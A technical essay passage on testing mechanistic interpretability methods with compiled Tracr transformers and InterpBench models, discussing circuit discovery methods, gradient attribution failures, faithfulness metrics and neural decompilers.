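Among learned sorting programs that could use counting heads or other numerical variables, the best reached 99.83% accuracy on inputs of at most eight tokens from a vocabulary of eight. It had three layers with eight heads each. Unlike the RASP program, the learned programs don't need to count, because those without counting heads or other numerical variables did slightly better, at 99.99%.

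Friedman and colleagues examined a smaller sorting program with two layers of four heads. One of its first-layer heads compares positions with tokens:

| query position | key token |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3 |
| 1 and 2 | 1 |
| 3 to 6 | 4 |
| 7 | 0 |

If the input contains a 1, the head makes the output 1 more likely at positions 1 and 2. If it contains a 4, the head makes the output 4 more likely at positions 3 to 6. This is a useful guess because small numbers come early in a sorted list. On 0 0 0 1, it favours 1 at positions 1 and 2, where the correct output is 0, so other parts of the program have to outweigh it. A more elaborate pair of heads in two layers carries a token from an early position to later ones, and one from a late position to earlier ones. The whole program has about 300 lines, not counting the weights that combine these results into an output.

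Many learned heads compare positions rather than the contents of the input. In Friedman and colleagues' figures for all the RASP tasks, 79% of the categorical heads in the first layer use the position as the query and 83% use it as the key, so at least 62% must compare one position with another. With one match per row, such a head retrieves whatever is at a fixed position, regardless of the tokens.

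Part of the problem is that good tables are hard to find by training. A program with two heads can reverse strings of any length, but training doesn't find it. Friedman and colleagues set some parts of a model to this solution by hand, started the rest at random and trained the model on strings of up to 16 tokens. The inner weights of the MLP and the final classifier always started at random.

| part also left random | accuracy in three runs (%) |
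|---|---|
| none | 99.9, 99.9, 80.8 |
| the MLP's choice of variables | 95.1, 94.1, 95.3 |
| first head's predicate | 99.1, 83.9, 78.2 |
| first head's choice of variables | 35.5, 44.1, 41.8 |
| second head's predicate | 37.9, 40.3, 18.5 |
| second head's choice of variables | 17.1, 13.7, 20.2 |
| all of these | 23.2, 23.6, 24.1 |

The second head's predicate is "equal to", which the restriction allows. Yet training did not find it in any of the three runs, even with the right variables in place. The learned programs also fell further behind standard transformers on larger tasks, by more than 50 percentage points in the hardest setting. Their unusual sorting methods may therefore partly reflect this way of training rather than a general tendency of transformers.

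### Training an ordinary transformer to follow a program

*InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) trains the parts of a transformer to play the same roles as the parts of a compiled model, without constraining the form of its weights. Of its 86 trained models, 85 follow Tracr programs and one follows a simplified version of a circuit proposed for GPT-2 small. That circuit picks the right name to complete sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to".

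To train a model, Gupta and colleagues assign each attention head of the compiled model to a random head in the same layer of the new model, and each MLP to the MLP in that layer. The new model has up to four heads per layer, so some heads have no role in the program. Training uses interchange interventions, which run a model on one input but replace the output of one component with the output that component produces on a different input.

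Take a program that replaces each token with the number of smaller tokens. On 3 1 2 it returns 2, 0, 1, and on 1 2 3 it returns 0, 1, 2. If the counting head of the compiled model receives its output from 1 2 3 while the rest runs on 3 1 2, the compiled model returns 0, 1, 2. Training the new model combines three losses:

| loss | output taken from the run on 1 2 3 | required result on 3 1 2 |
|---|---|---|
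| interchange | head assigned to counting | 0, 1, 2 |
| strictness | a component without a role | 2, 0, 1 |
| behaviour | none | 2, 0, 1 |

Geiger and colleagues proposed the interchange and behaviour losses earlier. Gupta and colleagues added the strictness loss because models trained without it often used other components too. They trained their 16 main models until neither kind of intervention produced errors on validation inputs. For 69 later models, they disturbed at once several components without a role, so that these could not act as backups for each other. Two of the later models, which count smaller and larger tokens, gave the required result in more than 99.9% of interventions of both kinds.

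These tests fix what the counting head must achieve, but not how it compares tokens. Gupta and colleagues note that they train each head as a whole and leave its query-key and value-output matrices free to divide the work. A head could even use "equal to" in place of "less than". Suppose it gives tokens equal to the query twice as much weight as the others and copies the tokens as one-hot vectors. On 3 1 2, leaving out the BOS token, it writes

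| | 1 | 2 | 3 | largest entry | tokens below it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| query 3 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 3 | 2 |
| query 1 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1 | 0 |
| query 2 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 2 | 1 |

An MLP can find the largest entry and count the other tokens below it, so the MLP performs "less than" instead of the head. Replacing the head's output with its output from 1 2 3 still gives 0, 1, 2, as the interchange loss requires. At least for inputs without duplicates, this model would pass every test even though its truth table differs from the program's. The attention supervision that Weiss and colleagues used would rule out this model because it trains the attention weights directly.

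### How realistic the InterpBench models are

To check how realistic their models were, Gupta and colleagues compared them with transformers trained on the same tasks in the usual way. For `frac_prevs`, they measured the KL divergence between the weight distributions of one MLP matrix (0 means identical distributions). They also applied ACDC, a method for finding a model's circuit by removing connections that have little effect. They then replaced the output of each component that ACDC had rejected with its average, and measured how closely the resulting accuracies followed those of the ordinary models.

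| compared with ordinary training | KL divergence of weights | correlation of accuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Tracr | 6.87 | 0.57 |
| interchange training without strictness | 0.12 | 0.86 |
| interchange training with strictness | 0.16 | 0.80 |

Both kinds of interchange training are much closer to ordinary training than Tracr is. The strictness loss may make the models slightly less realistic, but Gupta and colleagues consider the difference too small for a firm conclusion. Neither check tests the query-key matrices directly. The models are also unusual in that each performs a single task, which involves too few features to show superposition (storing more features than there are dimensions). Gupta and colleagues also found that the models' gradients were very small.

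Other interventions cast some doubt on whether the unused components are unused. In the model for `frac_prevs`, replacing any one of them with its average changed at most 9% of the outputs by 0.05 or more. Replacing all of them at once changed every output by at least 0.05. About 84% of the outputs were within 0.25 of the original, but 0.25 is a large error for a fraction between 0 and 1. Small effects of single components may add up, and training never exposed the main models to several disturbances at once.

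Setting components to zero had even larger effects. In the model that checks parentheses by subtracting two such fractions, zeroing the median component without a role changed 75% of the outputs. Gupta and colleagues concede that the intended circuits may not describe the models entirely accurately. They also note that such interventions can push activations far outside their normal range, and that many researchers consider setting them to zero unreliable.

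In 2026, *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* used the same technique to produce many models from each of six RASP programs. The programs decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four of them sort the list first, and the other two look for duplicates by counting. The researchers trained 100 transformers for each program, with different architectures and weights, and all 600 reached at least 96% accuracy.

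They then tested whether the models' internal representations reveal which program they follow. Their score is close to 1 if two groups of models have indistinguishable representations, and close to 0 if the representations are easy to tell apart. Models of the same program scored high. The four sorting programs averaged 0.43 among themselves, but only 0.01 when compared with the counting programs. The representations therefore keep traces of the program even when the weights change a lot, but the score compares whole layers, so it doesn't identify the comparison inside any one head.

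## What success on a compiled model shows about an interpretability method

When an interpretability method produces a surprising result about a trained model, researchers often can't tell whether the model works in a surprising way or the method is wrong. Lindner and colleagues compare research without compiled models to developing a microscope lens without ever looking at a familiar object through it.

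To draw conclusions about trained models from a test on compiled ones, researchers need three claims:

1. The program is the compiled model's mechanism.
2. A method that fails on compiled models is unreliable.
3. A method that succeeds on compiled models also succeeds on trained ones.

Lindner and colleagues don't make the last claim. They want researchers to treat tests on compiled models as "a minimum bar rather than a full validation".

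### Whether the program is the mechanism

A compiled model contains parts that don't correspond to anything in its program. The program `frac_prevs` needs one MLP followed by one attention head, but Tracr always alternates attention and MLP layers, starting with attention. The compiled model therefore has four layers, and the first and last write nothing. These empty layers are harmless as long as the scoring counts them as outside the mechanism.

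Unused values are less clear-cut. In the string-reversal program with a maximum length of 5, Tracr lists ten values for `opp_index`, but only five occur. The truth table of the head that moves the letters has a row for each of the ten. Someone who reads the weights will correctly find ten query values, and someone who records activations will correctly find the five that occur when the program runs.

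Two different predicates can behave identically. For example, with a causal mask, replacing "at most" with "always true" in `frac_prevs` changes no outputs. Experiments on the model's activations can't show which of the two the programmer wrote, so the answer "always true" correctly describes everything the model does even though the program says "at most".

The choice of inputs matters too. The reversal program first computes the length of the input. If all test inputs have the same length, the head that does this always produces the same number, so replacing its output with the one from another test input changes nothing, even though the head is part of the program.

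Such ambiguities also arise outside compiled models. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* cites a proof by Méloux and colleagues that one circuit can fit several algorithms and one algorithm can fit several circuits. A compiled model's program shows which algorithm the compiler started from, but it doesn't show that every other description is false. Researchers can therefore claim that the program is the mechanism only after they have specified what a correct answer should contain (the predicate, the matrix, or just the list of components involved) and which inputs it should hold for.

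### A gradient that misses the comparison

Gupta and colleagues argue that a method that can't find accurate circuits in their small InterpBench models won't give faithful results in state-of-the-art language models. Lindner and colleagues are more cautious, and concede that some methods might rely on features that real models have and compiled models lack. They don't give an example, but Tracr's attention heads provide one.

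Researchers can measure how much each connection in a model matters by changing one connection at a time, but this takes many runs. Gradient attribution is much faster because it needs only a few passes through the model to estimate the effect of every connection. It multiplies the gradient of the output by the size of the change.

The `smaller` head computes what fraction of the tokens smaller than the query are 1s. On the input 3 1 2, the query 2 selects only the key 1, which scores 100. The BOS token scores 50 and the other keys score 0, so the output is 1. If the score of the key 1 dropped to 0, attention would move to the BOS token and the output would drop to 0, so the true effect is −1.

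For attention weights $A_k$ and values $v_k$, the head's output is $o=\sum_k A_kv_k$, and its gradient with respect to a score is

$$\frac{\partial o}{\partial s_k}=A_k\,(v_k-o).$$

The key 1 scores 50 higher than the BOS token, so its attention weight is $1-1.9\times10^{-22}$, which rounds to exactly 1 in 32-bit arithmetic. The output is then also exactly 1, so the gradient is 1 · (1 − 1) = 0, and the estimated effect of removing the match is 0.

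A lower inverse temperature makes the estimate better but the head worse:

| inverse temperature | output | estimated effect | true effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.61 | −0.48 | −0.44 |
| 10 | 0.99 | −0.07 | −0.99 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0 | −1.00 |

When a query selects several keys, the gradient can be nonzero. For example, query 3 selects keys 1 and 2, each with weight 1/2, and their values are 1 and 0. The output is 1/2, and the gradient with respect to key 1's score is 1/2 · (1 − 1/2) = 1/4. Lowering that score from 100 to 0 therefore has an estimated effect of −25, while the true effect is −1/2. The estimate is 50 times too large, but it does show that the score matters. If both keys had the same value, the gradient would be zero again, this time correctly, because removing one key wouldn't change the average.

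The damage is worst in programs where each query selects one key. In the sorting program, the second head uses `target_pos` only in its keys, and each query selects exactly one of them, so the gradient is practically zero for the counting head and the MLP that compute `target_pos`. Yet replacing the counting head's output on 3 1 2 with its output on 1 2 3 would make the model return 3 1 2 unsorted.

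The gradient with respect to the *value* of a selected key is its attention weight, which is 1. Gradient attribution would therefore find the tokens the second head copies but miss the comparison that selects them.

A common remedy, integrated gradients, averages the gradient over several points between the original and the changed score. The gradient for the query 2 is large only when the score is close to 50, so with ten evenly spaced points, the estimate lies between 0.13 and 2.5 times the true effect, depending on how close a point comes to 50. For the sorting program, even a perfect average in the second head wouldn't be enough. Lindner and colleagues build an MLP with a numerical input by dividing the input range into buckets with one output each, so the gradient is zero inside a bucket.

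A gradient method that fails on this model has a real weakness, but one that appears only when attention is nearly all-or-nothing. Attention in trained heads is usually softer, so researchers need to know why a method failed before rejecting it.

### Circuit discovery on two Tracr programs

The first published tests on Tracr models concerned circuit discovery, the search for the components and connections behind a model's behaviour. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) introduced a method called ACDC in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*. ACDC starts at the output and works backwards, replacing the signal on one connection at a time with the signal from another input. If the output changes by less than a chosen threshold, ACDC permanently removes the connection. The method doesn't use gradients.

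"Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability" tests ACDC on five tasks with known or published circuits. Two of these are Tracr programs, one that computes the fraction of "x" tokens and one that reverses a list. ACDC did poorly on both when it replaced activations with those from other inputs. When it replaced them with zeros, it recovered both circuits perfectly at any threshold above zero.

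Researchers expect the opposite in trained models, where many consider zeros unreliable. A likely explanation is that Tracr gives any two inputs of the same length the same position vectors. Swapping these vectors has no effect, so ACDC discards connections that both programs need. Setting the vectors to zero removes the position information and shows that it matters. Unused connections in a Tracr model carry only zeros, so replacing their values with zeros changes nothing.

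*Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues, 2024) used the same two programs. Its method, Edge Pruning, gives each connection a number between 0 and 1 that mixes the original signal with one from a corrupted input. Training pushes as many of these numbers as possible to 0 while keeping the output close to the original. Edge Pruning also recovered both circuits perfectly.

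On GPT-2 small, the method's circuit for completing sentences with the correct one of two names had 2.65 times fewer connections than the best earlier method's, and it described the outputs just as faithfully. The Tracr test couldn't have revealed such a difference, because ACDC with zeros already had a perfect score there.

A much cruder rule should pass the same test. It keeps every component that writes anything other than zero, and connects two components if one writes to a dimension that the other reads. In a Tracr model, this finds the circuit without running the model. In a trained transformer, practically every component writes something and reads from the whole residual stream, so the rule would keep everything.

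### What a method could exploit

The crude rule works because Tracr gives each variable its own dimensions. A compiled comparison head has other convenient properties that trained heads lack:

| compiled head | what a method can do with it | trained head |
|---|---|---|
| each value has its own axis | read the truth table from $W_{QK}$ | values lie along unknown directions |
| variables share no dimensions | trace connections through non-zero weights | variables overlap |
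| selected keys have equal weights | read the selector from the attention pattern | weights vary with distance or degree of match |
| the softmax is saturated | round weights to all or nothing | small differences can carry information |
| no layer normalisation | split each score exactly into separate terms | each score depends on the length of the whole vector |

Lindner and colleagues warn that tools might exploit such properties. Some of these properties have caused trouble in practice. The method that translates trained models into D-RASP failed on five formal languages because the models relied on layer normalisation. Testing the method on Tracr models could not have revealed this weakness. Rounding the attention weights would also destroy the stopping signal of the small sorting model that writes one number at a time.

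Success on a compiled model therefore doesn't imply success on a trained one. The models in InterpBench, which follow Tracr programs but have trained weights, help test how often methods that succeed on compiled models also succeed on trained ones.

### Scores on InterpBench

Gupta and colleagues tested five circuit discovery methods on their 16 main models. One was ACDC. Another was edge attribution patching (EAP), which uses a single gradient for each connection, and a third was EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), which used ten points. The other two were versions of subnetwork probing, which uses gradient descent to learn which components or which connections to remove, depending on the version.

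They scored each method by its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen connection inside the circuit above one outside it. ACDC did best overall:

| compared with ACDC | chance that ACDC has the higher score | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| EAP | 0.91 | 0.00006 |
| subnetwork probing on components | 0.74 | 0.0004 |
| EAP-IG | 0.56 | 0.10 |
| subnetwork probing on connections | 0.54 | 0.03 |

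A chance of 0.5 would mean no difference, so the last p-value looks too small for a chance of 0.54. With 16 scores for each method, the unpaired test that the paper names would give a p-value of about 0.7, so the reported p-values probably come from comparing the methods model by model. If so, ACDC's lead over connection probing is consistent across models but tiny.

The benchmark distinguished methods that earlier tests could not. Conmy and colleagues had found ACDC and subnetwork probing about equally good on a handful of tasks, two of which used compiled models.

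The poor result for EAP resembles the gradient example. Gupta and colleagues suggest that the models' very small gradients could explain it, and that training the models until the interventions produced no more errors may have made the gradients so small. EAP-IG, which doesn't depend on the gradient at a single point, did far better. Gupta and colleagues don't say whether the gradients vanish in the attention heads or elsewhere, so the resemblance may be superficial. Still, if the training procedure caused the small gradients, EAP's low score partly reflects how they built the benchmark.

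A perfect score also doesn't show that a method found out what the heads compare, only that it found the right heads. Gupta and colleagues trained each head as a whole, so they also score it as a whole. A method that finds only a connection to a head's values gets the same credit as one that finds the connections to its queries and keys.

Gupta and colleagues also ran ACDC on the original Tracr models. Its AUROC for connections was at least as high on these models as on the InterpBench models in all but five tasks, and its AUROC for components was at least as high in almost all tasks. For the same program, then, the circuit was usually at least as hard to find in the trained model as in the compiled one.

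Later work has added methods and models. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) compares a method called CircuitLasso with EAP and EAP-IG on 16 InterpBench models by counting wrong connections. CircuitLasso and EAP-IG had identical results on 11 models and differed by at most one connection on the others. Both mostly made the same kind of mistake:

| | missed connections per model | share of errors that are misses |
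|---|---|---|
| CircuitLasso | 1.90 | 81% |
| EAP-IG | 1.65 | 75% |

Misses made up 72% of plain EAP's errors. Vanishing gradients would produce misses, but so would connections whose signal hardly varies between inputs, as in the reversal program.

*MIB* (2025), a benchmark for circuit discovery and related methods, includes one model trained in the InterpBench way to pick the right name in a sentence. This model's circuit is known, so *MIB* reports AUROC for it. Where no circuit is known, *MIB* measures *faithfulness*, which is how well the model still performs when the circuit works normally and everything outside it is replaced with other signals. Faithfulness is the usual substitute for ground truth in pretrained models, so it matters whether it works.

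### The same methods on pretrained models

Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, ran four methods on ten InterpBench models and on four tasks that pretrained language models perform. They ran each method 30 times per task and cut every resulting circuit to the size of the known or published one. The table shows how often the circuits gave the same answer as the full model on new inputs, with signals from other inputs replacing everything outside the circuit. (For years, any later year counts as correct.)

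| circuit | InterpBench, average | names | years | docstrings | acronyms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| known or published | 99.0% | 99.0% | 99.7% | 34.0% | 87.7% |
| EAP | 86.7% | 90.5% | 95.8% | 27.9% | 84.3% |
| EAP-IG | 99.9% | 98.1% | 99.7% | 34.5% | 83.0% |
| ACDC | 97.9% | 94.7% | 98.7% | 36.0% | 85.5% |
| subnetwork probing on connections | 98.2% | 85.6% | 99.8% | 37.2% | 33.1% |

EAP-IG had the highest average on all ten InterpBench models, but on only one of the four pretrained tasks. Subnetwork probing came second on InterpBench but did very poorly on acronyms. Geng and colleagues limited it to 300 updates, however, and it might do better with more. Choosing a method by its InterpBench results would have worked well for names but badly for acronyms.

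Failure on InterpBench didn't reliably predict failure on the pretrained tasks either. EAP's average on InterpBench is low mainly because its circuits matched only 26% and 59% of the answers on two models. On the pretrained tasks, it stayed within ten percentage points of the best method. This contradicts the strong claim that a method that fails on InterpBench can't be trusted on larger models, at least if success means matching the model's answers.

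Matching the full model's behaviour doesn't alone show that a circuit is the right one. In most of the InterpBench models, EAP-IG's 30 runs produced 30 different circuits, and on average these matched the full model at least as well as the known circuit did. Many of the differences may be trivial. Geng and colleagues included every outgoing connection of each component in the known circuit, whether or not the program needs it, so two circuits can differ only in connections that do nothing.

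Their main question was whether faithfulness picks the better of two circuits of equal size. They measured it by how closely the circuit's output probabilities match the full model's, and called a pair misranked if the circuit with the higher faithfulness matched fewer of the model's answers on new inputs. With signals from other inputs as replacements, the shares of misranked pairs were

| circuits found by | InterpBench | pretrained models |
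|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG | 2.5% | 24.4% |
| EAP | 7.2% | 15.9% |
| ACDC | 8.4% | 20.6% |
| subnetwork probing on connections | 16.2% | 13.2% |
| all four | 8.7% | 18.0% |

Faithfulness was thus misleading about twice as often on pretrained models. The methods at the top and bottom of the table also swap places, partly because ties can't count as misranked and many of EAP-IG's circuits on InterpBench matched every answer. The comparison isn't fully controlled, since the two groups differ in tasks and models.

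The errors can be large. Geng and colleagues compared the known circuit of an InterpBench model that swaps neighbouring elements of a list with altered versions of the same size. When the replacement values were zeros, the worse circuit scored higher on faithfulness in 72% of comparisons. In those cases, it matched the model's answers 61 percentage points less often than the better one, on average.

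They trace the problem to the replaced signals, which change the inputs of the remaining components. A circuit can score well because it still works with the replaced signals rather than because it resembles the mechanism. To test this, they took 100 misranked pairs and restored some of the original signals without changing the circuits. The better circuit then scored higher on faithfulness in 96 cases. They had selected pairs with clear and repeatable errors, so the figure doesn't apply to all misranked pairs.

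In this case, a failure on models with known mechanisms pointed to a problem that was worse in pretrained models. EAP's low scores on two InterpBench models had no counterpart in pretrained models. Replacing signals disturbs any transformer, but very small gradients may be specific to how Gupta and colleagues trained their models. Whether a failure carries over seems to depend on whether the model of interest shares its cause.

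### Decompilers trained on Tracr weights

A method can also learn from compiled models. In *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, Thurnherr and Riesen (2024) generated about 533,000 random RASP programs of 5 to 12 lines and compiled each with Tracr. They then trained a transformer to translate the weights back into the program. The transformer takes each weight matrix as one token, labeled with the matrix's shape, place and role, and outputs the program piece by piece.

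They tested it on 1,000 new programs in two ways. In the first, it predicted each piece from the correct program up to that point. In the second, it continued from its own output, as it would in practice.

| | continues the correct program | continues its own output |
|---|---|---|
| identical to the original program | 30% | 26% |
| runs without errors | 60% | 91% |
| gives the same outputs as the original | 41% | 73% |

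The paper's abstract reports exact matches for over 30% of programs and equivalent outputs for over 70%, but these figures come from different columns of a table. In realistic use, the decompiler reproduced about a quarter of the programs exactly.

The other programs with the right outputs are hard to judge. In one published example, the original takes the absolute value of a count and the decompiled program replaces negative numbers with 0, which is a trivial difference because counts are never negative. But two programs can also produce the same outputs through different comparisons, and testing outputs can't distinguish this from a trivial difference. In a sample of 10,000 programs, about 60% gave the same outputs as at least one other program on 1,000 test inputs, although only about 5% were exact duplicates.

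Requiring an exact match may be too strict a standard. Thurnherr and Riesen point out that different programs may compile to the same weights. No method could then determine the original program text from the weights alone, and a decompiler that produced an equally correct program would be marked wrong.

They don't claim that their decompiler works on trained models, whose weights are dense and unstructured. The decompiler also has about a thousand times as many parameters as the models it decompiles. Even rotating the residual stream would probably make it fail, because the rotated matrices would look nothing like those in its training data.

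Thurnherr and Riesen suggest training the decompiler on compressed Tracr models to make the weights more realistic. But compression can change how a model works, as it apparently did with `target_pos`, so the decompiler might learn from partly wrong labels.

### Testing on known programs before moving to GPT-2

*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* uses compiled programs more modestly, to check a score before applying it elsewhere. This is the score that separated sorting programs from counting programs by comparing the models' internal representations.

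The study then applied the score to GPT-2 and Pythia, two families of pretrained language models, on the task of picking the right name. Earlier work had found that GPT-2 small and medium share a circuit and that Pythia models of all sizes share a different one. The scores were consistent with this, averaging 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them.

This second test covers what the compiled programs leave out, such as weights learned from ordinary text, but its ground truth is less reliable because the earlier circuits may be incomplete and the families differ in more than their algorithm. The method also needs an identified circuit first, because it creates variants of a pretrained model by changing components outside that circuit. Some results remain unexplained, such as the unusually high similarity between one of the smaller Pythia models and GPT-2 medium.

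The two tests together are still stronger evidence than either alone. Agreement with the earlier circuits would have meant little if the score had failed on the RASP programs, and success on those programs alone would not have shown whether the score works on language models.

### The case for a minimum bar

On a strict reading, even calling success on a compiled model a "minimum bar" goes too far, because the crude rule about non-zero weights passes, while a gradient method that works well on softer heads may fail. The best defence of compiled models is that researchers can find out *why* a method gave the wrong answer, not just whether it passed. This is rarely possible in a trained model, where they would first have to establish the right answer.

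Researchers can also change one property of a compiled model at a time and keep the program as ground truth. If a gradient method misses a comparison, they can lower the inverse temperature. Lowering it from 100 to 10 keeps the `smaller` head's outputs on 3 1 2 within about 0.02 of the program's and raises the gradient for a single selected key from 0 to about 0.007. If the method then finds the comparison, saturation was the cause. To check whether a method depends on one-hot axes, they can rotate the residual stream, which makes the rule about non-zero weights fail. Neither change involves training, which can replace the mechanism during compression.

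Compiled models can also pose the question that studies of language models have made most pressing, which is whether attention or an MLP does the comparing. Two short programs can check whether the first of two numbers is smaller than the second:

```
in_attention = selector_width(select(tokens, tokens, <)) > 0

first  = aggregate(select(indices, 0, ==), tokens)
in_mlp = first < tokens
```

With a causal mask, `in_attention` and `in_mlp` give the same answers on every pair of numbers. On the input `3 7`, the head in `in_attention` selects the 3 because it is smaller than 7, and an MLP only has to check that the number of selected positions isn't zero. In `in_mlp`, the head fetches the 3 whatever its size, as the attention heads in GPT-2 small fetch the start year. An MLP then compares the 3 with the 7.

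On the input 3 7, the heads in `in_attention` and `in_mlp` both attend from the 7 to the 3, so the attention pattern doesn't distinguish the two programs. On 7 3, the head in `in_attention` attends to the BOS token, while the head in `in_mlp` still attends to the first number. A method that reports a comparison in both heads would be wrong about the one in `in_mlp`, and it would probably make the same mistake about GPT-2.
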